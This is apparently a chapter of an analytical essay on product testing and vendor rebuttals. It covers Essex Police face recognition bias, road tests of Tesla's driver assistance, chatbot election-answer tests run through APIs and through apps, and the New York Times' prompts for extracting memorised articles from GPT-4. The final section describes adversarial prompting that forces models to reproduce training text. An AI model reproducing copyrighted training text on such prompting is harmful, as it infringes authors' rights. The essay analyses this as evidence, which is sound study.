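As the threshold rises from 45 to 60, the gap in false alerts almost disappears, while the gap in correct identifications between Black and white men grows from five percentage points to nine. When women are included, that second gap stays at three or four points across this range. The laboratory did not find the differences in correct identification at 55 statistically significant. The schedule may explain part of them, because more Black volunteers attended on the day the software performed best. The Cambridge result is stronger evidence of a gap, and nothing in the laboratory's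 figures suggests that a higher threshold would remove it.

Essex Police acknowledges that a lower threshold may reduce bias in correct identifications, though with more false alerts. The Cambridge researchers thought the force could safely lower it. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would find 1.7% more of the people on the watchlist but add 0.23% to false alarms, and that this was not necessarily worthwhile.

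The first of those percentages is a share of wanted people, and the second is a share of all passers-by, apparently checked against the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000. An average Essex deployment scans about 34,000 faces against a watchlist of 2,000. At the laboratory's rates, the lower threshold would add about one correct alert every 11 deployments and almost one false alert every deployment. On those figures, Taylor's advice looks reasonable. But Essex has had less than a tenth of the false alerts that the laboratory's rates predict, and if that ratio held at a threshold of 51, the extra correct and false alerts would be about equal.

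### The pause and the restart

Essex Police stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025. Jennings attributes the pause to three false alerts in nine days. One involved a very poor image, and another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third involved a side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46. No false alert in the laboratory's test had scored above 61, so a threshold just above that would have prevented every false alert in the test but not this one. In response to the false alerts, the force raised the minimum face size in both the watchlist and the live video.

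Essex Police has also said that it paused because of the Cambridge findings. In March 2026, the public learned of the pause from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to the audit, but the audit took place in November, after the cameras had stopped.

By then the system had scanned 2.59 million faces and raised about 350 correct alerts and four false ones. About 1% of alerts were false, or one for every 650,000 faces scanned, and both rates are excellent for passers-by. The force also checked its past deployments and found no disparity between groups after an alert. This check could not detect the problem Cambridge had found, because the system raises no alert when it misses a wanted person. Measuring that problem would require knowing which people on the watchlist had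 walked past, and the force does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists.

Deployments resumed in April 2026, with the threshold still at 55. Corsight had told the force that it had reduced the disparity in correct identifications, so the studies may not describe the software now in use. The company announced that the restarted cameras had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. A run without false matches leaves none to compare by race. Your Thurrock's *Essex Police make 38 Live Facial Recognition arrests in May* (2026) put total arrests since August 2024 at 162.

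The home secretary announced in January 2026 that the number of live facial recognition vans would rise fivefold to 50. In August, civil liberties groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned introduction of the cameras (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live Face Recognition*). Police used them for the first time in Cambridge in the autumn (McMillan, 2026, *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*) and in Norwich on 21 November (Greatest Hits Radio, *Live Facial Recognition technology deployed in Norwich police operation*). Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath on 25 November, with equipment from South Wales Police. With this many forces scanning crowds, there could eventually be the 20 or so false alerts needed for a useful comparison, provided that forces using the same software and threshold pool their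 records and estimate the ethnic make-up of the crowds.

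## Road tests of Tesla's driver assistance and the charge of misuse

A Tesla shows its driver only whether the driver assistance is on or off, not a threshold of the kind that critics and vendors of face recognition can argue about. When a campaign group filmed a Tesla running into child-sized dummies in 2022, the company accused the testers of misusing the product. The strength of that response depends on whether the system was on, whether it was the product the testers were criticising, and whether Tesla should have prevented the misuse.

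Tesla sold two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the speed. Full Self-Driving (FSD), a $12,000 upgrade in the summer of 2022, also changes lanes and drives on city streets. Despite its name, it needs an attentive driver. McFarland quoted Tesla's warning to drivers that FSD "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" in *Tesla ‘full self-driving’ debate escalates with legal threats, banned videos*.

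### The dummies on the racetrack

The Dawn Project, a US group that campaigns against unsafe software, released its film on 9 August 2022 as a television advertisement calling for a ban on FSD. According to *Industry experts cast doubt over controversial Tesla Full Self Driving failure tests*, the group had run the test on 21 June at a Californian racetrack, using a 2019 Model 3 with FSD Beta 10.12.2, then the latest version.

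The car news site Electrek reprinted the group's description of its method in *Tesla self-driving smear campaign releases ‘test’* (2022). A professional driver brought the car to 40 mph, switched FSD on as it entered a lane of traffic cones, and did not touch the wheel or pedals for about 100 yards. A dummy stood still in the middle of the lane. The car hit it in all three runs the group published, at 24, 27 and 25 mph.

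The group concluded that FSD does not "even slow down" for a child in plain view. But by its own figures, the car lost about 15 mph before it reached the dummy. Either FSD slowed the car, but not enough, or FSD was off and the car was coasting. Three runs are also very few, since software that hit the dummy only 37% of the time would still hit it in all three about one time in 20.

The Dawn Project's founder, Dan O'Dowd, runs Green Hills Software, which makes operating systems for aircraft and cars. IOL's *Tesla demands removal of video of cars hitting child-size mannequins*, a syndicated Washington Post story, noted that this potentially made him a competitor of Tesla. *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* (Stumpf, 2022) reported that he had also just run for the US Senate with a ban on FSD as his only issue and received 1.1% of the vote. These interests are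 a good reason to check his film carefully but do not show that it was wrong.

### Evidence that the system was on

The day after the film came out, Electrek reported that FSD had never been on. In the film's shots of the car's screen, the planned-path line stayed grey, and the steering wheel icon that appears when FSD is on was missing. The driver had pressed the control stalk, apparently without effect. Electrek suggested that FSD would not start because it relied on map data and the group had used a closed track.

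The Dawn Project replied with a sworn statement in which the driver, Art Haynie, said he believed FSD was on. He cited a warning on the car's screen as proof, but Electrek recognised it as the one that appears when an owner accepts the FSD agreement in the settings menu. The statement was therefore good evidence only of what Haynie believed. Techdirt argued that a driver who wrongly thinks the system is on is also a hazard. That is true, but the fault would then lie in a confusing display or a careless driver, whereas the advertisement accused Tesla of selling software that runs over children.

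Raw footage from inside the car gave the group better evidence that FSD had been active. Stumpf wrote that the screen appeared to show it engaged, and John (2022), in *Raw footage shows Tesla FSD Beta was active*, conceded the point on a Tesla news site. Electrek accepted it too, but noticed that the new footage did not match the published results. In the first run, an alert to take hold of the wheel appeared well before the impact, and the car hit the dummy at less than 20 mph. Electrek had correctly said that the advertisement's pictures did not show FSD working, but it was wrong to claim that the group never activated it.

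Some critics claimed that Haynie had overridden the system. Tesmanian, a fan site, reported that a blurred message in the film resembled the warning drivers get when they press the accelerator, which stops FSD from braking. The camera never showed the pedals. A blurred message is weak evidence of fraud, but the group could have ruled out fraud by pointing a second camera at the driver's feet.

Tesla might have settled the matter with the car's logs. Consumer Reports (2021) noted that after a fatal crash in Texas that year, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the logs recovered so far showed Autopilot was not enabled. Tesla's lawyer cited no logs against the Dawn Project, only Electrek's reading of the video.

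Tesla owners ran their own tests, with mixed results. Tesla North's *Is Tesla's FSD Beta Software Safe?* (2022) describes one in which Jon Herrity used the same version of FSD and got the opposite result. (For an earlier attempt, he had made a dummy from his daughter's clothes, stuffed with newspaper, and a balloon for the head.) Other owners' cars hit their homemade dummies. InsideEVs' *Tesla Demands Removal Of Video Ad Suggesting Its EVs Will Kill Kids* pointed out that the owners could have manipulated their videos just as easily as O'Dowd. Some owners used real children, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, warned people not to.

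O'Dowd released a second film, made on a public street, with similar results. FSD probably stopped for some dummies and not for others, depending on the dummy, the road and the speed. The videos don't show how often FSD would have stopped for a child.

### Tesla's letter

In *Cease and Desist* (2022), a letter dated 11 August, Tesla's lawyer Dinna Eskin demanded that O'Dowd take down the videos and retract his claims within 24 hours. She accused him of "unsafe and improper use" of FSD. She said the system does recognise children and, "when utilized properly", reacts to prevent a collision or make it less severe. O'Dowd refused, and his group put another $2 million into promoting the film.

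Eskin did not say what the improper use was. Most likely it was that Haynie kept his hands off the wheel after the car had told him to take it. An attentive owner would probably have braked for a child, but a test of whether the software brakes has to leave the braking to the software. Eskin's objection therefore does not rebut the claim that FSD failed to stop, though it is a good objection to using the film to predict how many children FSD will hit while drivers watch the road.

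Eskin's best evidence came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent testing organisation. In its tests, a 2022 Model 3 and a 2022 Model Y both avoided child dummies crossing the road, but the institute was rating automatic emergency braking, not FSD. Eskin wrote that every Tesla has emergency braking. This complicates the company's argument that FSD was off, because the emergency braking should still have acted unless Haynie overrode that as well.

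### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer with a popular YouTube channel, compared a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot with a Lexus that carried lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Luminar, which makes lidar, supplied the Lexus. Rober tested both cars in fog and rain, then against a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Lexus stopped, but the Tesla drove through the wall. George (2025), in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall*, quoted his conclusion that "Tesla's optical camera system would absolutely smash through a fake wall".

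Tesla fans replied that Autopilot was off. Rober then posted raw footage in which Autopilot was on but disengaged 17 frames before the impact. He said he had not touched the pedals and did not know why it disengaged. At 30 frames a second, 17 frames last a little under 0.6 seconds. A car at 40 mph covers about 33 feet in that time and needs roughly twice that distance to stop under hard braking, so Autopilot had already failed to respond in time when it switched off.

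Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* connected this with an NHTSA investigation of Teslas that hit emergency vehicles. In those crashes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car, on average, less than a second before impact. Counting only crashes in which the system is on at impact would therefore leave out many of its failures. Electrek reports that a crash counts as an Autopilot crash if the system was on in the five seconds before impact.

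According to Tesla North's *Busted* (2025), viewers also noticed that Rober switched Autopilot on at 39 mph in the published video and at 42 mph in the raw footage, which suggests that the clips came from different takes. Using several takes is harmless if the Tesla hit the wall in all of them, but viewers needed to know how many there were and what happened in each. Luminar promoted the video, which gave viewers another reason to ask about the takes.

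The more important objection was that Rober had tested Autopilot rather than FSD, Tesla's more advanced system. Dnistran (2025) reported in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* that Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, repeated the test with FSD on. Paul's Model Y, which had Tesla's older onboard computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2, failed to detect the wall on every attempt, and he had to brake himself. A Cybertruck with the newer computer, better cameras and FSD 13 stopped every time.

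Owners of new cars, but not of cars only a few years old, could therefore fairly say that Rober's result did not apply to their version of FSD. Because the Cybertruck also relies on cameras alone, its success disproves Rober's broad claim about Tesla's camera system, but his result still holds for Autopilot in the car he used. Paul changed the vehicle, computer and software at once, so his videos do not show which made the difference. Few drivers will encounter a painted wall, and Electrek thought the fog and rain tests mattered more.

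### The empty driver's seat

In April 2021 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, deliberately misused a Tesla to see whether the car would prevent it. Jake Fisher, its head of car testing, sat on top of a buckled seat belt in a 2020 Model Y, because Autopilot switches off if the driver unbuckles. He turned on Autopilot while driving on a closed half-mile track, then stopped the car by setting its speed to zero. He hung a small weighted chain on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, slid into the passenger seat without opening a door, and reached over to raise the speed. The car drove up and down the track with nobody in the driver's seat and gave no warning. It stayed under 30 mph, and safety crews stood by.

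Fisher was testing whether the car enforced Tesla's rule against leaving the driver's seat, so Tesla could not answer the demonstration by citing the rule. A fairer objection is that no manufacturer can stop a determined person, and Fisher took several steps that nobody takes by accident. But the car checked for a driver only by measuring forces on the steering wheel, so it could not detect an empty seat or a driver who, without any chain, kept one hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

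Consumer Reports argued that carmakers should keep drivers from using such systems in "foreseeably dangerous ways". This did not look difficult, since General Motors already used an infrared camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and Tesla's seats already contained weight sensors for the airbags and seat belt warnings. Five weeks later, an owner reported that his new Model Y used its cabin camera to detect inattention. A 2023 press release from The Dawn Project, *Dawn Project Video Shows Tesla's Driver Monitoring System Fails*, reported that the system still failed in tests on a public road with a sleeping driver, a teddy bear and an empty seat.

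Consumer Reports showed that drivers could misuse Autopilot, but not how often they did or what harm resulted. NHTSA had closed its first Autopilot investigation without identifying a defect trend. A later investigation covered 956 crashes, and InsideEVs reports that the investigators found trends in 467 of them. In one group of these crashes, the Tesla hit something ahead when an attentive driver would have had time to respond.

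NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, the report that closed the later investigation in 2024, attributes "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes" to the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role, and judged Tesla's checks on driver attention too weak for such a permissive system. Tesla had concluded in a December 2023 recall that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances. These findings are strong evidence that the company shared responsibility for misuse by inattentive drivers, but they are much less informative about people who set out to trick the car.

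NHTSA soon opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the fix were still crashing. Part of the fix required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. An optional, easily reversed safeguard does little for the drivers most likely to need it. Tesla's advertising may also have encouraged misuse. A letter from Senator Markey's office cites a California judge's December 2025 ruling that the company had marketed Autopilot deceptively.

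### The school bus in Austin

On 12 June 2025, shortly before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, the Dawn Project staged a public test there of a Model Y running FSD 13.2.9, the latest version. The Austin Chronicle reported that the person in the driver's seat entered a route and touched neither the wheel nor the brakes. As the car accelerated to 25 mph, a bus driver switched on a school bus's flashing red lights and extended its stop sign, and a volunteer put a dummy in the car's path, according to Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe for U.S. Roads?* (2025). The group later said the test recreated the conditions of a 2023 crash in North Carolina that critically injured a child.

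The Dawn Project (2025) announced that the car had passed the bus and hit the dummy in all eight runs. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* reported six. With 95% confidence, eight failures out of eight would put the true failure rate in that set-up at at least 69%, and six out of six would put it at at least 61%. The discrepancy therefore hardly affects the result, but it does show why testers should publish a log of every run.

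Accounts also differ on whether the car braked. The group said it did not, while CleanTechnica (2025) wrote that it braked too late. A car at 25 mph needs about 26 feet to stop even if it brakes hard at once. If the dummy appeared closer than that, no car or driver could have avoided it. The school bus is the better part of the test because a car that stopped for it, as the law requires, would not have reached the dummy, provided the lights came on early enough.

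Carscoops raised the usual objection that Tesla's product, by then called FSD (Supervised), is for a "fully attentive driver". An attentive driver could have stopped for the bus, so the test does not show how often supervised cars would hit children. That objection would not apply to a taxi with nobody at the wheel. But the Chronicle was wrong to call the test car a robotaxi, since it was running the software that Tesla supplied to ordinary owners. The group could have applied its result to the taxis only with evidence that they ran the same software or failed in the same way.

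Later in 2025, NHTSA began investigating whether FSD was breaking traffic laws. Its *PE25012 Open Resume* lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. These reports prompted the investigation and are not its findings. They give no failure rate because they do not cover drives without incidents. NHTSA's list of media reports behind the investigation includes journalists' test drives for MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes, but not the Austin demonstration.

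## Election questions put to chatbots through the developer interface

Much of the argument over the painted wall was about whether Mark Rober had tested the right Tesla system. Chatbot companies raise a similar objection when someone tests a model through the developer interface (API), which programmers use to call the model directly. Voters mostly use a consumer app, where the company adds its own instructions, tools and warnings. Meta and Google raised this objection after a 2024 test of election answers, and Anthropic raised it after a 2026 test.

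### What the app adds

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the company gives the model a system prompt before the user's question. This is a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes instructions on political neutrality that go into every conversation on the site. If web search is on, the model can look up and read pages before it answers. When someone asks about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots, the site also shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan guide for voters.

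A programmer who calls the same model through the API decides whether to include a system prompt, what it says, and whether to turn on web search. No banner appears, because the API returns only an answer and the programmer's software controls what else the user sees. Anthropic also runs automated classifiers that look for signs of misuse, such as deceptive campaigning. The company does not describe these as limited to the consumer site, and an ordinary question about polling hours should not trigger them there or through the API.

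Of these additions, web search probably affects accuracy the most. A model's training stops well before polling day, as *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) points out, so it has to get current information about a race from web pages. A banner may keep a voter from acting on a wrong answer, but it doesn't correct the answer. Instructions on neutrality are unlikely to correct a wrong registration deadline.

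Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions about the 2026 midterms, each in three versions, to test whether its models search the web when they should. Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of the questions and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. The company concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". This overstates the result, because the test measured whether the models searched, not whether they found the right page or gave the right answer.

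### The 2024 test

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, tested five models through their APIs: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini Pro, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. According to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* (2024), the organisers brought together more than 40 people, including election officials from both parties, AI researchers and journalists. Teams of two to six read the answers on a shared screen, checked the facts and voted on whether each answer was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased.

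The organisers drew the questions from the FAQ pages of local election offices and from recent local controversies, and the experts added their own. The questions were not meant to trick the models. Every team asked where to vote in a particular zip code.

The teams fully rated five models' answers to 26 questions, for a total of 130 answers. Team majorities judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. GPT-4 had the lowest share of inaccurate answers, at 19%. Claude's share was nearly half, and the other three models were each above 60%, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). None of the five correctly stated that Texas bars voters from wearing a MAGA hat at the polls. Four gave Nevadans a registration cutoff weeks before the election, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019. Gemini denied that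 any voting precinct existed for a zip code in a mostly Black part of Philadelphia.

The questions were ordinary, and believing a wrong answer could have serious consequences, but the percentages are rough. GPT-4's 19% is five answers out of 26, so its true rate on questions like these could be from about 7% to 39%. The standard was also strict, because even a long answer counted as inaccurate if it contained any untrue or misleading information. The faults ranged from dead links to fabrications. The experts could see which company's model had written each answer, which may have influenced their ratings.

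One flaw in the test concerned the settings, which limited the length of the models' output and cut off some long answers. The organisers passed these answers to the raters unchanged, reasoning that this was how the models behaved. Doing so may have raised the share of answers judged incomplete, and a voter using an app might have received the whole answer.

### The companies' replies

The organisers sent each company the questions, its own model's answers and the ratings. Meta objected most strongly. Its spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers, while the public would use Meta AI, a chatbot then available in WhatsApp and Instagram. He said that Meta had put the same questions to Meta AI and that most responses had directed users to official sources. Google also noted that the test had used the API, through a third-party service,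 rather than the consumer Gemini app.

Anthropic did not dispute the method. It pointed to a pop-up, announced after the test, that would send American users to TurboVote, and acknowledged that the pop-up would not reach the API at first. OpenAI said it was committed to accurate voting information and would keep improving, but did not mention the API. Mistral did not reply.

Meta and Google were right that the test did not measure what voters would see in their apps. Proof News acknowledged that the consumer versions might perform better or worse, but still suggested that the findings raised questions about the companies' election pledges. The objection to testing through the API is strong on this point. Google had promised to restrict election answers in Bard, as its chatbot was then called, and in its AI search feature, and answers from the API are no evidence of whether it kept that promise.

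Roberts, much like Amazon in its rerun of the ACLU test, gave little evidence. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%, and he did not report how many of the remaining answers were right. If Meta AI had referred 60% of users to an official site and misinformed half of the others, one user in five would have received a wrong answer. A referral helps a voter, since the official site should have the correct information. But a tester has to count referrals separately from correct answers, because a chatbot can also avoid mistakes by answering very few questions.

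On another occasion, Proof News showed examples of debunked election misinformation to five consumer products. Its *What's Up With ChatGPT?* reports that ChatGPT failed to debunk the misinformation. This shows that using the consumer app did not guarantee a good answer, but the questions were different from those in the January test, so the result does not show how much the choice between the app and the developer interface matters.

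### Seven chatbots before the 2026 midterms

The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test before the midterm elections of November 2026. Its founder, Page Gardner, announced interim results on 26 October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, starting on 24 July, the research firm Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

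The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. This is a good defence against the charge that they invented unnatural questions, though people may write longer questions to a chatbot than to a search engine.

In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Gardner put the error rate on these questions at a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The 2024 and 2026 tests used different questions and standards, so the drop from 51% to 13.9% does not measure how much chatbots improved.

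NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported the responses to the test. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection deserves an answer, since its result was the worst of the seven. If the researchers reached Claude through the API and its competitors through their consumer products, the difference in channel could account for some of the gap between them and distort the ranking.

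Unlike a missing banner, missing web search could explain why an answer was wrong. An unrelated scandal provides some evidence about whether search was on. On 20 October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data, and the nonprofit then checked its collected answers for the firm's numbers. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) counted 869 answers that quoted them, including 147 from Claude. Wedgewood published its first poll only in June 2026, so Claude almost certainly found the numbers through a web search. Search was therefore on for at least part of the test, although it may have been off for the questions about voting logistics.

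The fake polls also show that search can introduce errors. Most of the answers cited polling websites that had accepted Wedgewood's figures in good faith. A model that searched every time, as Anthropic wants, would have been more likely to make this mistake.

How much the objection could excuse depends on how many of Claude's answers came through the API. Let q be that share, a the error rate through the API and w the error rate on the web:

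overall error rate = q × a + (1 − q) × w

Suppose Claude's web version was as accurate as ChatGPT, with an error rate (w) of 10%. If half of Claude's answers came through the API, 57% of those would have to be wrong to produce an overall error rate of one in three. If a quarter did, the overall rate would stay below one in three even if every API answer was wrong. If all of them did, the API's error rate would be one in three, and the result could not be used to judge the web version's accuracy.

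The nonprofit's check on the web interface is the right kind of evidence, and if it holds, the objection does not explain Claude's error rate. The objection would still be a fair point about harm, because a Claude.ai user who got a wrong answer about registration should also have seen a link to TurboVote. However, "comparable" is vague, and both sides could have given numbers instead. Anthropic could easily have asked the same autocomplete questions on its own website and published the answers.

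### Asking both channels the same questions

In a paired test, researchers put each question to the API and the consumer app on the same day and compare the answers. Using the same questions ensures that neither channel does better merely because its questions were easier. Testing on the same day matters because election offices change deadlines and polling places, and companies update their models without much notice.

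In this invented example, a tester puts 300 questions to both channels:

| | Right in the app | Wrong in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Right through the API | 185 | 15 |
| Wrong through the API | 55 | 45 |

The error rate is 33% through the API (100 of 300) and 20% in the app (60 of 300). The 230 questions on which both channels were right or both were wrong add nothing to the difference between the rates. It comes entirely from the other 70. With b for questions that only the API got wrong, c for those that only the app got wrong, and n for all questions:

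difference in error rates = (b − c) / n = (55 − 15) / 300 ≈ 13 percentage points

If the channel made no difference, each of the 70 disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other. Chance would then produce a split as uneven as 55 to 15 less than once in 100,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 19 percentage points. A company with this result could fairly object to anyone who gave 33% as its app's error rate, but it would also have to accept that the app was wrong in a fifth of cases and that the developer interface was wrong more often.

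A finding of no difference between two channels also means little without the number of questions asked. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions and the channels disagree on 30, with 15 favoring each channel. The measured difference is zero, but the true difference could be as large as about 11 points in either direction. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the margin shrinks to about 3 points.

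Models often answer the same question differently when asked twice, as Proof News noted, so a single disagreement between the app and the API doesn't show that they differ reliably. Asking each question several times on both would show which questions the app consistently handles better. Raters should not know which of the two an answer came from, so the tester has to remove banners and formatting before they see it, and record separately whether a banner appeared. The tester should also note the model version, because a company may give free users of its app a smaller model than a programmer would choose, and testing through the API could then make the product look better than it is.

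Comparing the app with the API measures the combined effect of everything the app adds. To separate these effects, a tester can repeat the questions through the API with web search turned on, then again with the app's system prompt if the company has published it. Anthropic made a related comparison for influence operations, in which its latest models refused nearly every task with training and safeguards in place, while two of them completed more than half without the safeguards.

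### When other companies build on the model

Meta responded to the 2024 test by saying that Llama 2 was a model for developers. If so, testing it through a developer interface tested the product Meta was offering them. Proof News pointed out that other companies build apps and websites on these models, so voters may use one of the models without knowing it. Llama 2 was already available in the chatbots Perplexity Labs and Poe.

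Roberts said that developers who built on Llama 2 were responsible for adjusting it and adding safety measures. This division of labour is reasonable if developers know what they have to fix. When the reporters asked how Meta advised developers to handle election questions, he pointed to the company's responsible use guide, which did not mention elections. Meta had also promoted the safety testing it did before releasing the model, and a developer could easily have concluded from this that little more work was needed.

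Anthropic's case is similar. In 2024 it was looking for a way to give API users something like the TurboVote pop-up, but its 2026 post describes the banner only on Claude.ai. A small company that runs a local news chatbot on Claude would have to build its own warning and remember to turn on web search. If the nonprofit collected its answers through the API, its one-in-three figure may be a better guide to what that company's readers would get than a test of Claude.ai.

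Poe or Perplexity Labs could have added instructions, search or links to official sites to the models they got through the developer interface, and the 2024 test did not check whether they had. The test showed that developers were getting models that often misinformed people about voting. Finding out how many voters received those answers would have required putting the same 26 questions to the finished products as well.

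## Prompts described as hacking or as unrealistic

Companies also object to the prompts testers use. OpenAI told a court that The New York Times had paid someone to hack its products, and Meta called a newspaper's tests of its chatbots "manufactured". Whether such an objection matters depends on what the tester claims. A single example proves that a chatbot can produce a given output, however odd the prompt. To show that it often does so, a tester needs a sample of real users' prompts and the replies they received.

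### The New York Times and the opening sentences

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Exhibit J of the complaint gave more than 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing substantial parts of Times articles.

In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's lawsuit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes OpenAI's claim that the newspaper "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the results in Exhibit J. OpenAI said this person had exploited a bug with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. According to Silicon Republic, the company also complained that even then the tester had to feed in portions of the articles.

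In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024), The New York Times called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false." The newspaper had given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of Times articles and recorded how the model continued them. It said it had to do this because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

The number of attempts hardly matters to whether GPT-4 had memorised the articles. Suppose a model that had never seen an article could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is generous. Its chance of getting 100 words in a row right would be 0.5^100, or about one in a million trillion trillion. Even 100,000 attempts would not make luck a plausible explanation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024) reports that OpenAI itself attributed the outputs partly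 to "regurgitation", the reproduction of training text. Breaking OpenAI's terms can expose a tester to legal action without changing what the model produced.

OpenAI's objection is much stronger against the claim that people use such prompts to read the Times. Someone who can type the opening of an article often has the rest of it too, although a paywall may show a non-subscriber only the opening. The Times cited press reports of people using ChatGPT to get around paywalls, but those people used its browsing feature, which fetched the page from the web, so the reports do not show anyone extracting memorised articles.

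Judge Sidney Stein ruled on the motion in April 2025 in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). The hacking dispute mainly concerned the claim of contributory infringement, under which OpenAI would be liable for helping its users infringe copyright. Stein let this claim proceed. He held that the examples, together with widely publicised reports of users doing the same, made infringement by users plausible. He distinguished the case from an older one in which the only infringer a legal publisher could name was its own lawyer, who had artificially recreated the publisher's compilation of judgments.

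OpenAI's criticism of the Times resembles that older case, which had reached a later stage. Stein was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true. He did not decide whether the prompts were fair or how often users obtained Times articles.

### Twenty-four conversations in 20 million

Evidence about real use came from a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had to hand over to the Times and the other news publishers suing it. OpenAI reported in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' works, a rate of 0.00012%. It put the rates found by the publishers' own experts at between 0.000002% and 0.00011%.

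This is the right kind of evidence, and it supports what OpenAI said in 2024 about how people use ChatGPT. But at a rate of 1.2 per million, ten billion conversations would still contain about 12,000 reproductions. Many may be short, since the longest OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words.

The publishers argue that the sample is skewed. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began. OpenAI had also replaced over a million conversations selected for the sample because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. According to the publishers, this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web.

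The replacements alone probably made little difference to the count of 24. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers and their expert had expected 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, to contain relevant material. For the count to reach even 200, the replaced conversations would have had to contain verbatim reproductions at nearly 80 times the rate of the others.

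The deletions are a more serious problem, because people who delete their conversations may use ChatGPT differently from those who keep them. OpenAI also introduced a filter to block regurgitation, so a rate measured with the filter on is weak evidence about earlier use. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 88 million records from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

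Both sides also ran new tests. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen works and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. By the rule of three, up to about 0.4% of the works could still be vulnerable to such prompts. He then used adversarial prompts, designed to force the text out, on 19 works and extracted an average of 2.3% of their content after more than 9,400 attempts.

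Experts for three groups of publishers used over 250 million prompts, along with unreleased models and settings available only through the developer interface. By OpenAI's account, they extracted text from less than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each. OpenAI called these attempts "extreme", which is a good reason not to treat them as ordinary use. But the results are stronger evidence of memorisation than the percentages make them seem. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, so just under 2.6% could be well over 200,000 articles.

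After the Supreme Court's decision in another copyright case, Cox v. Sony, the publishers dropped their claims that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by users, which were the claims that depended most on users' behaviour. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that Stein dismissed those claims permanently in August 2026. The publishers' own request for a ruling without trial covers only training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). On 2 November, Rijo reported that the court had not yet decided whether the training was fair use, the copyright exception OpenAI relies on.

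### Meta's "manufactured" use

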